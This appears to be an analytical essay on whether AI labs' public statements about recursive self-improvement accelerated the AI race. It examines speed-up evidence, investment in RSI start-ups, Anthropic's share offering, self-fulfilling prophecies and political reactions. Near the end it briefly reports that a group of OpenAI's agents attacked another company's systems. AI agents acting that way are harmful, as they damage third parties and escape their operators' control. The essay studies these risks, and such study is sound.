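METR's estimate measures the effect of building tools such as coding agents, not of announcing plans for RSI. A coding agent that saves a researcher two days would save the same time in a lab that had never mentioned RSI. The faster period begins in October 2025, the month in which OpenAI announced its dates, but the models Anthropic had at that point came from research that began earlier. OpenAI's livestream can't have sped up work that was already finished, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic reacted to it.

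If anything, Anthropic's statements lagged behind its work. In its public August risk report, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under double in a private version that METR read, and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

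Other explanations of the speed-up involve neither announcements nor AIs doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a pseudonymous blogger's ongoing thread begun in 2024, offered a simple one in response to METR. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to think a problem through before answering. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025, perhaps just because Anthropic was getting the same benefit a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

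Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, but that most of it may still be due to work done by AI.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, made a similar argument about OpenAI after METR published a second report, on a jump in how well the company's models predict text. OpenAI had failed to scale up that stage of training for two years, gw wrote, and then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. gw did not insist that this was true, only that it was the explanation to beat.

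Computing power is another candidate. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but labs also need computers to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}.$$

If AI doubles the effective labour and nothing else changes, research goes about 1.46 times as fast. If the lab also doubles the computers it uses for experiments, research goes twice as fast. Tadepalli argued that Anthropic would have had strong reason to buy more computers as its researchers got more productive, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once those purchases are counted. One could reply that AI caused those purchases too, by making each extra computer more useful.

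The money for computers comes partly from coding agents. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies it tracked, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. A company that sells a coding agent will also use it to write its own code, and the revenue pays for more computers. The company can therefore automate much of its research without adopting recursive self-improvement as a goal, let alone announcing it.

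However, better AI probably did not yet speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating on its own. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated in September that this feedback was too weak, though it seemed to be getting stronger. Suppose each improvement leads to another half its size. A gain of 10% brings a further 5%, then 2.5%, and the gains never add up to more than 20%. To keep accelerating, a lab in that position has to keep adding staff and computers. An announcement that helped it get them would speed up the race even if it didn't change any rival's mind.

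Published results can also change the payoffs in the two-lab game. Anthropic's redactions kept its methods from competitors, but the competitors still learned that the methods work. A lab that had expected a small lead from racing alone might now expect a large one, which would raise its payoff from 2 to 4 and turn the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. The same results might convince another lab that the danger is closer than it thought and that waiting is worth more. METR's report gave the public its best evidence so far, but nobody can be sure how it affected Anthropic's rivals.

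### Race rhetoric between countries

An announcement should most affect people who knew least beforehand. OpenAI's main competitors already knew a lot, while a government or a new company deciding whether to enter the field would have known much less. The research on race rhetoric is mostly about governments.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate dangers. They acknowledged that the talk partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a limited number of researchers and China had announced ambitious national goals. But they warned that a race could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

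Ó hÉigeartaigh was much blunter in 2025, when he concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies, and that many of the people who talk about a Chinese threat stand to gain from it through investment or looser rules.

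The looser rules would matter even if China ignored all of this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians cite the race as a reason not to regulate AI, as Senator Ted Cruz did when he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". In the two-lab game, removing a rule that would have slowed a racing lab raises the payoff for racing.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the race is between American companies, then OpenAI and Anthropic were describing something true when they said they were working towards RSI, which counts in the announcements' favour. But if China is not racing, its leaders are in much the same position as the lab that put $p$ at 0.3. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race with China takes hold, and a dated target from a leading American lab would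 make that story easier to believe. This is the most plausible way an announcement could have started a race that would not otherwise have happened.

There is little evidence yet that the announcements sped up the race. NBC News reported on 4 October 2025 that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence", more than three weeks before OpenAI announced its dates. By the time of that report, though, Altman and Zuckerberg had both publicly named superintelligence as their companies' goal.

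## Whether the goal drew in investors' money

Announcing the goal could also speed up the race by attracting investment. Investors who think RSI will give one company a lead its rivals can't close have a reason to fund that company's researchers and computers. There is good evidence that some investors find RSI attractive, but it is much less clear that the labs had to announce the goal publicly to raise money from them.

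### Start-ups founded on self-improvement

In May 2026 Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up about four months old, announced that it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The company had fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Its founders had held senior posts at Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Salesforce.

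The company openly called self-improving AI the "fastest path to superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. It plans to build AI that improves AI before turning to other sciences. GV, the Alphabet-backed venture fund that co-led the round, argues in *Recursive Superintelligence* that AI can improve itself because AI is code and can now write code. Investors had offered so much that the company might have raised $1 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*.

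Inherent, a London company, raised a smaller seed round of $50 million. Its research aims include mechanisms for RSI that "expand human agency", according to Pulse 2.0's *Inherent Raises $50 Million Seed Round To Build AI Agents*. One of its investors, Radical Ventures, supplied the most direct evidence for the critics' claim. In *The Race for Recursive Self-Improvement*, Rosenberg explained why his firm had invested. He wrote that AI leaders increasingly expected RSI to be the main route to superintelligence, and that all the major labs were working on versions of it. He probably relied on AI leaders' public statements to learn what they expected. But his examples of progress were published research systems, such as DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which he could have cited even if no lab had ever set a target date.

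Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, the founders of Mirendil, left Anthropic in December 2025. Mehta had helped start Anthropic's work on automating research. In June 2026 they raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026). The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led the round, argued that most of the big labs had built a platform for automating research but had little reason to let competitors use it. It also pointed out that Anthropic had blocked its Fable 5 model from doing advanced AI research for customers. On this argument, the labs' secrecy helped Mirendil raise money by leaving a gap in the market.

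Mirendil also allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In March its founders were negotiating to raise $175 million at a $1 billion valuation and planned to apply AI to fields like biology and materials science, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. By late June, Anthropic's post had suddenly raised RSI's profile, and Mirendil's lead investor was promoting the company as a way to automate AI research. The round had grown slightly, but the valuation was still $1 billion. This shows no sign of a premium for RSI, but it is a weak test because the investors may have settled the price in the spring and probably knew the whole plan by then.

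Other start-ups raised more without promising RSI. The Next Web (2026) compared Mirendil with Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $6 billion at a $32 billion valuation, and Thinking Machines Lab, which had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Both launched without a product and relied on their founders' reputations. AI companies raised about $202 billion in venture capital in 2025, close to half the world total. Recursive, Mirendil and Inherent together raised $900 million, equal to less than half a percent of the AI total.

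The number of these companies may matter more for safety than their budgets. They can buy far fewer computers than the frontier labs, but an agreement to pause would have to cover every one of them.

### Anthropic's 2023 investor deck

Anthropic was pitching investors on something like RSI years before these companies existed. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on slides it had obtained from one of Anthropic's funding rounds. Anthropic sought up to $5 billion over two years and planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI then available. This was the "AI self-teaching" model that the Future of Life Institute later held against the company. Anthropic also told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

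The words "self-teaching" are weaker evidence than they look. TechCrunch took them to refer to constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. That is much less than a model designing its successor. The promise of a lead that nobody could close is nearer to RSI. In the two-lab game, such a lead corresponds to the higher payoff that makes a lab race whatever its rival does.

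Whatever Anthropic meant by self-improving AI, it told investors about it years before it published its figures on automation. It raised $450 million in May 2023, and by the end of October Amazon and Google had promised up to $6 billion more. The excitement over ChatGPT and the cloud companies' wish for a large customer probably did more to attract this money than one phrase on a slide. But Anthropic clearly did not need to tell the public about self-improving AI to raise money on it.

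This only partly answers the critics. A private pitch reaches only some investors and helps only the company that makes it, while public statements can help other companies raise money too. Rosenberg could use the major labs' interest to justify funding Inherent because that interest was public. If the labs' announcements did attract money, much of it may have gone to new companies instead of the labs themselves.

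### OpenAI's dates and its $1.4 trillion plan

OpenAI published its two targets on 28 October 2025, the day it completed its restructuring. The restructuring turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests, and left a nonprofit foundation in control. That day, Altman also described commitments to about $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure and said that a share offering was OpenAI's most likely path given how much capital it would need. The targets may well have been part of the pitch to investors, since an automated researcher would help justify spending that much on computers.

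However, OpenAI had already arranged much of this. It had announced large deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom over the previous six weeks. SoftBank had warned in the spring that a planned $40 billion investment could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Completing the restructuring therefore secured a lot of money, and would have done so even if Altman and Pachocki had never mentioned an AI researcher. Because OpenAI announced the restructuring and the targets on the same day, nobody can tell from the timing how much investment the targets added.

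### What Anthropic told shareholders

Anthropic had less choice about what to disclose once it wanted to sell shares to the public. American law requires a company to describe the important risks and lets investors sue if it misleads them. This makes the offering documents more trustworthy than a blog post, although the company also writes them to sell shares.

Anthropic filed the first public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the core business plan as "closing the loop", or RSI, and understood Anthropic to be claiming that it would lose to its rivals without RSI. This fits the claim Willison had highlighted, in which the company described its methods for getting more from the same chips as a competitive advantage. Investors were therefore putting money into Claude's ability to help build better versions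 of itself.

Anthropic presented the same work as a danger. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A week later it added a warning that faster research might let its models' abilities get ahead of its safety work. It also admitted that it had once noticed a large acceleration in its own research only afterwards, and that this could happen again, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

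Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and impersonally, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. This counts somewhat against the theory that labs talk about catastrophe to excite investors, because Anthropic seems to have decided that investors would prefer to hear less about it.

The blogger John Gruber (2026) had gone further in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, written after he read a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus. He argued that the offering made sense only to someone who believed Anthropic was about to win a race to "a godlike super intelligence". On that view, almost all the money Anthropic raised was a bet on something like RSI.

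Anthropic's revenue may have drawn investors for more ordinary reasons. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports another $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, a rate of $68 billion a year. Private investors valued the company at close to $1 trillion in May, about 15 times that annual figure. This is an expensive valuation, but investors could accept it without believing that anyone would build a superintelligence.

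Gruber's argument is stronger when applied to Anthropic's spending. By November the company had committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing, equal to about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Those commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast, and recursive self-improvement is one reason to expect that.

They may also put more pressure on Anthropic than its new shareholders can. Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, while its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that the company eventually charged $83, in the largest share offering ever. At that price, Anthropic's part of the proceeds comes to about $66.5 billion before fees. By Mowshowitz's count it already had $131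 billion in hand, so it could have paid for its near-term research without the offering, though it will need more for the computers.

### Separating RSI from the boom

The order of events in 2026 doesn't show what investors were paying for. On 7 May Jack Clark told Axios that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Anthropic then raised $65 billion and filed confidentially for its share offering "amid a boom in AI shares", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Soon Design Its Own Successor, Raising Control Concerns*. *When AI builds itself* came out after that, so it can't have attracted the $65 billion, but it could have helped with the share offering, which Fortune (2026) noted the company was then preparing for.

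A rough check is to compare Anthropic's valuation with its revenue. If investors had begun to pay extra for recursive self-improvement, the valuation should have risen faster than revenue. In the table, the figures in the first two rows come from Anthropic's funding announcements, and those in the third are approximate.

| Funding round | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
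|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | close to $1 trillion | almost $50 billion | about 20 |

The ratio of Anthropic's valuation to its revenue nearly halved during the months when the labs said most about recursive self-improvement (RSI). Revenue therefore grew more than enough to account for the whole rise in valuation. The goal of RSI may still have added to the valuation, because the ratio usually falls as a company grows and might have fallen further without it. Claude's help in building the products may also have produced some of the revenue.

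A better test would take two groups of AI companies with similar founders and revenue, one that pitches RSI and one that does not, and compare how their valuations changed after an announcement such as OpenAI's:

$$\text{effect} = \Delta V_{\text{RSI}} - \Delta V_{\text{other}}$$

If valuations rose by 60% in the RSI group and by 50% in the other (invented figures), the announcement might account for ten percentage points and the general boom for the rest. But there are too few RSI start-ups for a reliable comparison, and their founders are often famous enough to raise money on almost any idea. Investors' records would be more useful. If a fund had turned down an RSI company in September 2025, then invested that November and given OpenAI's targets as the reason in an internal memo, that would show what the announcement changed. No fund seems to have published anything like this.

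### The rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using its most advanced new models to improve later ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, their highest close so far, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). One might have expected them to fall if investors were paying for recursive self-improvement.

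One day's move is poor evidence, especially on a day with other large news. Reuters had reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributed most of the rise to rumours about this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the early gain at about 8%, so roughly half of the rise came later in the day. The shares had also gained more than 10% in the previous session, before Anthropic announced the wait. They had been trading for only seven days and had touched $73.85 the week before, so their history was too short and volatile to establish what a normal day looks like.

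Even if the wait had caused the whole rise, the reason for it would be unclear. Investors might have thought that a voluntary limit would prevent stricter laws. They might also have concluded that Anthropic must be close to RSI if it needed a limit, in which case the limit would have attracted money for the goal.

### Warnings that recruit builders

Warnings about AI may have helped labs raise money long before any of them announced RSI as a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for about two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part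 in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman's remark about DeepMind has some basis, though he may have been teasing. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Explaining why superintelligence would be dangerous requires explaining how powerful it would be, and a reader who believes in the power but not the danger has a good reason to build it.

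Yudkowsky was not building or selling a frontier model, so if Altman is right, even warning openly about a technology without pursuing it, which seemed the safest of the four alternatives, can speed up its development. This effect was probably strongest when the idea was obscure. In 2010 a rich investor could first learn about AGI from a warning, but by 2026 few investors can have needed Anthropic to tell them that the technology might be powerful.

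## Whether the outcome came to seem inevitable

Critics also think the announcements made recursive self-improvement (RSI) seem inevitable. If legislators, investors and rival labs all believe that someone will build it whatever they do, each has less reason to hold back, and their shared belief may bring it about.

### Merton's bank run

The sociologist Robert Merton explained this kind of process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a story about a bank. In 1932, the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails. The rumour was false when people joined the queue, but anyone who believed it can now point to the bank's failure as proof. Merton thought this process was unique to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect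 on its orbit.

In another of his examples, which is closer to AI, two countries believe that war between them is inevitable. Each therefore answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles of weapons grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

A lab that expects RSI to arrive anyway may think that it would only lose its place at the frontier by waiting. An investor who turns down an RSI company may expect someone else to collect the returns, and a government may expect that limiting its own companies would help another country's. If enough of them act on these beliefs, RSI comes sooner, and afterwards it looks as though nobody could have stopped it.

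People often act on such a belief before they have checked it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, explains this by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a depositor has savings $D$, thinks the bank will fail with probability $\pi$, and would pay a cost $c$ in time and trouble to withdraw. Withdrawing makes sense if

$$\pi D > c.$$

If someone has $1,000 in a bank and withdrawing it is $10 worth of trouble, withdrawing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the bank fails is above 1%. A lab or government that thinks coming second would be ruinous can reason the same way. Investors face nearly the opposite problem, because backing a worthless project loses their money while staying out only forgoes a gain. Biggs therefore explains investment bubbles differently, saying that people join after they see earlier investors get paid.

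### When the prophecy would fail

Biggs sets two conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. The belief has to cause the outcome, so that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. At least some of the people involved also have to misunderstand this and think their belief merely described the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is the reason, so Biggs does not count the practice as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

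Expecting RSI would not bring it about if the technology ran into a barrier that no amount of money or effort could remove. Expectations would also make no difference if one capable developer was going to build RSI regardless. The expectation would then be accurate without being a cause, like a rumour that a bank is insolvent when it already is. Labs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are in roughly this position, because each races whatever it expects the other to do. Expectations matter much more in a Stag Hunt.

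A prediction can even prevent what it predicts, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". If the labs' forecasts frightened governments into stopping recursive self-improvement, the forecasts would be wrong but would have done a great deal of good.

The labs' leaders probably don't meet Biggs's second condition, that people don't realize their own actions are producing the result. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI steers towards RSI to stay at the frontier, so he already knows that the labs' choices are bringing it about, and explaining this to him would change nothing. Legislators and the public are more likely to mistake a company's plan for something inevitable.

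Research on real bank runs is another reason for caution. Runs forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but Biggs found little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail. In the Chicago panic of 1932, which inspired Merton's story, the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. Solvent banks kept the confidence of their large depositors, who knew more about their finances. Rival AI labs resemble those large depositors because they already know a lot about each other's work.

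Merton put more faith in institutions than in education, which he did not expect to end false prophecies. He pointed out that American bank suspensions fell from 2,276 a year around the 1929 crash to 28 a year in the twelve years after deposit insurance and other banking laws came in. An insured depositor can ignore what other depositors believe. But the economy also recovered in those years, so insurance can't explain the whole drop. Biggs cites an estimate that state insurance schemes halved the suspensions due to runs in the 1920s, but runs caused only a small proportion of suspensions. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a reliable way for each lab to check that its rivals had slowed down.

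### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call RSI inevitable may mean that someone will build it eventually, that someone will build it soon, or that no policy can affect how it happens. Only the last of these would make restraint pointless. Let $q$ be the chance that someone builds RSI and $h$ the chance of a catastrophe if they do, so that

$$\text{overall risk} = q \times h.$$

Even if $q$ is 1, safety rules that cut $h$ from 20% to 10% (invented figures) would halve the risk.

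Policy could also affect the timing. Suppose the computing power behind the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful, which is roughly what Epoch AI has estimated. Effective computing power then grows 13.5-fold a year. If governments managed to freeze the size of training runs, better algorithms would have to supply all the growth, and five years of progress would take

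$$5 \times \frac{\ln 13.5}{\ln 3} \approx 12 \text{ years}.$$

The delay would be shorter if AI sped up the search for better algorithms, as it probably already does. But even a few extra years would help people trying to solve alignment.

Jeff Clune, who helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, makes the clearest argument from inevitability. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe. This is almost exactly the reasoning that critics worry about. But Clune also thinks that the benefits outweigh the risks and that self-improving systems can help find and fix the weaknesses of other AI models, so he might well have done the same work if he had thought recursive self-improvement was avoidable. He has also thought about the question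 for more than a decade, so he did not get the idea from OpenAI's livestream.

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that such AI almost emerged by itself from enough data and computing power. He also thought authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies held back, and he saw no way to enforce a halt. Quartz highlighted his description of the period ahead as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable".

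In the same essay, Amodei criticised people who treat a general argument about incentives as proof that AI will destroy humanity. His own argument against slowing down was also a general one about incentives, and he seems to have examined it less sceptically. The method for building powerful AI may be simple, but using it at the frontier takes huge numbers of chips, which are much harder to hide than the method itself.

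By September, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and the hack of Hugging Face had alarmed him. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He added that developers should pursue RSI "very carefully, if at all", which suggests he did not think it was unavoidable.

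Two months later, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he had changed his mind about slowing AI but not about stopping it. Even the change about slowing may be smaller than it looks, since in January he might not have counted a delay of a year or two as "substantially" slowing AI, and he already wanted chip export controls and some regulation. The bigger change is that by November he wanted a law to prevent full RSI, which implies he thought a law could prevent it.

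Pachocki's position is also mixed. He wrote that RSI is where the current path leads, but that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed", either by steering the work towards safety or by agreeing to slow it down. Favaro and Clark, who called RSI "not inevitable", also said that the future depends partly on "what we choose to do" if current trends continue.

| | Will someone build it? | How soon? | Can people still affect how? |
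|---|---|---|---|
| Clune | Inevitable | Gives no date | Yes, by working on safety |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Stopping powerful AI is "untenable" | Powerful AI perhaps within 1–2 years | Yes, through narrow regulation |
| Favaro and Clark, June 2026 | Not inevitable | Perhaps before institutions are ready | Yes |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Yes, if the current path continues | AI increasingly drives its own development within a few years | Yes, by steering or slowing |
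| Amodei, November 2026 | AI cannot be stopped, but a law could prevent full RSI | Already starting in a partial form | Yes, through legislation |

All of them think people can still affect how it happens. Clune and Amodei's case for building the technology depends on this, because they argue that careful people will build it better. They can't consistently use inevitability as an argument against safety rules, though a politician who hears only the word "inevitable" might make that argument.

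Some researchers expect superintelligence but would rather reach it another way. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that developers aim for AI that does research with people, instead of AI that improves itself without them, and argues that this would be both safer and faster. If it is right about the speed, even a lab that cared only about winning would have a reason to keep people involved.

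### Do people give up when they hear it?

The idea that nobody could stop AI was common in Washington before OpenAI set its dates. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses, most of them from the technology industry, gave about 15 hours of testimony. One theme she found was that AI is inevitable. She also found that participants dismissed alternative ways to govern it as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Because she studied how people argued, her method can't show whether the argument changed any votes.

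Leach also quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new. They lose that freedom as equipment, investment and habit build up around their first decisions. RSI could become harder to stop in this way even if nobody thought it inevitable. Anthropic's computing commitments are an example, because the company now needs enough revenue to pay for them.

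Researchers could test whether talk of inevitability makes people give up by telling one randomly chosen group that RSI is unavoidable, telling another that it depends on political choices, and giving a third an unrelated text. They would then compare the groups' support for regulation and willingness to act, such as by writing to a legislator. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on RSI.

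The closest experiments tested messages about topics other than inevitability. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation. So a short text can change what people want from the government, but these messages worked by making people more optimistic, whereas fatalism would have to work by making them feel powerless.

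AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* comes closer to addressing powerlessness. It reports that people who think AI replaces human workers are less satisfied with democracy and take less part in politics, including in discussions of technology policy. To test whether the belief was the cause, the researchers ran experiments in the UK and the US in which they described a future where AI either replaced workers or created jobs. They concluded that describing AI as replacing workers worsened attitudes to democracy. But a person can expect AI to destroy jobs without thinking it unstoppable, so this supports the critics only indirectly.

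The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, which tested 17 kinds of message about climate change on 31,324 US residents. Positive messages did most to encourage collective action. If the same holds for AI, the labs could make their warnings more useful by also telling people what they can do. But it may not hold, because climate change is a familiar subject with established campaigns to join.

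Surveys show little sign that the public has given up on regulation. In August 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation of AI, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. But only 36% trusted the federal government to regulate AI properly in a Fox News poll cited by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compared with 39% in 2023. The three-point drop could easily be chance. Confidence was already low before the labs announced anything about recursive self-improvement, so their announcements can't have caused most of the doubt.

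Telling people that governments are powerless to regulate AI might still reduce support for regulation. The US survey in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trust the government to regulate AI are more likely to support regulation. But the survey can't show whether trust causes support or whether people who already favor regulation are more inclined to trust regulators.

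A reader poll in Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* shows how easily the question of whether AI should be stopped gets confused with whether it can be. According to the headline, readers believe it is too late to stop AI, yet 46% of the 1,787 who responded wanted to stop its development immediately. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentage is weak evidence about the wider public. Still, someone can want AI stopped and believe that nobody will stop it. Fatalism might only make that person less likely to act, without changing their answer to a pollster, and ordinary opinion surveys would miss that effect.

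### Two earlier predictions

Organised resistance to disruptive technologies is common in history, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that its direct impact was often short-lived. Restraint has lasted longer when governments backed it with rules or withdrew funding.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine. Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, international inspectors check members' nuclear material, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

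Kennedy had added "unless we are successful", so he was warning of something he thought people could prevent. His forecast looks like one of Merton's suicidal prophecies, although some countries would probably have gone without the bomb anyway because it was expensive or because an ally protected them. Even so, five of today's nine nuclear powers got their weapons after he spoke, and the treaty did not stop the countries that already had them from building thousands more. Nuclear restraint would therefore be a poor model for anyone who thinks a single RSI project could be fatal, but a better one for those who think each additional project adds to the danger.

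Supersonic airliners are a closer match for the argument that someone else will build it. In the 1960s the American government paid to develop one, and supporters argued that the country could not afford to fall behind Britain, France and the Soviet Union, which were building their own. Congress cut off the money in 1971. Other countries did go ahead, as the supporters had predicted, but the United States lost very little by staying out, since only 14 Concordes ever flew for airlines and the last of them retired in 2003.

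Congress had an easier decision about supersonic airliners than governments have about AI. The planes were noisy and expensive to run, and airlines soon lost interest, whereas AI companies' revenue is growing several-fold a year. If Concorde had made as much money as coding agents do, Congress might well have changed its mind.

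## Whether the warning reached the public and governments

In early 2026, people in Washington and Westminster still laughed at the idea of AI that improves itself, but by the end of November the British prime minister was warning about it. The labs' openness may have helped to change politicians' minds. However, AI models also became much more capable during the year, and in the summer a group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. Either development could have alarmed politicians who had read nothing the labs published.

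### June: Anthropic's warning

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, two days before Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he justified the order by the "new national security considerations" that such AI raises, but refused to burden the industry with heavy regulation. The order led to a confidential framework for the government to review frontier AI systems, in which companies take part voluntarily. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the framework.

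Anthropic's post reached people outside the technology press. Goldstein (2026) wrote about it for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. He thought Anthropic was right to warn people but had understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it. He noted that the word "China" never appeared in Anthropic's discussion of how to manage RSI, although he thought a global pause would be impossible without China.

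Goldstein's account differed from Anthropic's in some details. He wrote that Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than 11 months before, whereas Anthropic had reported that Claude could make a piece of training code run 52 times faster. He also expected the development of new models to become "instantaneous", which is inconsistent with the bottlenecks Anthropic had described.

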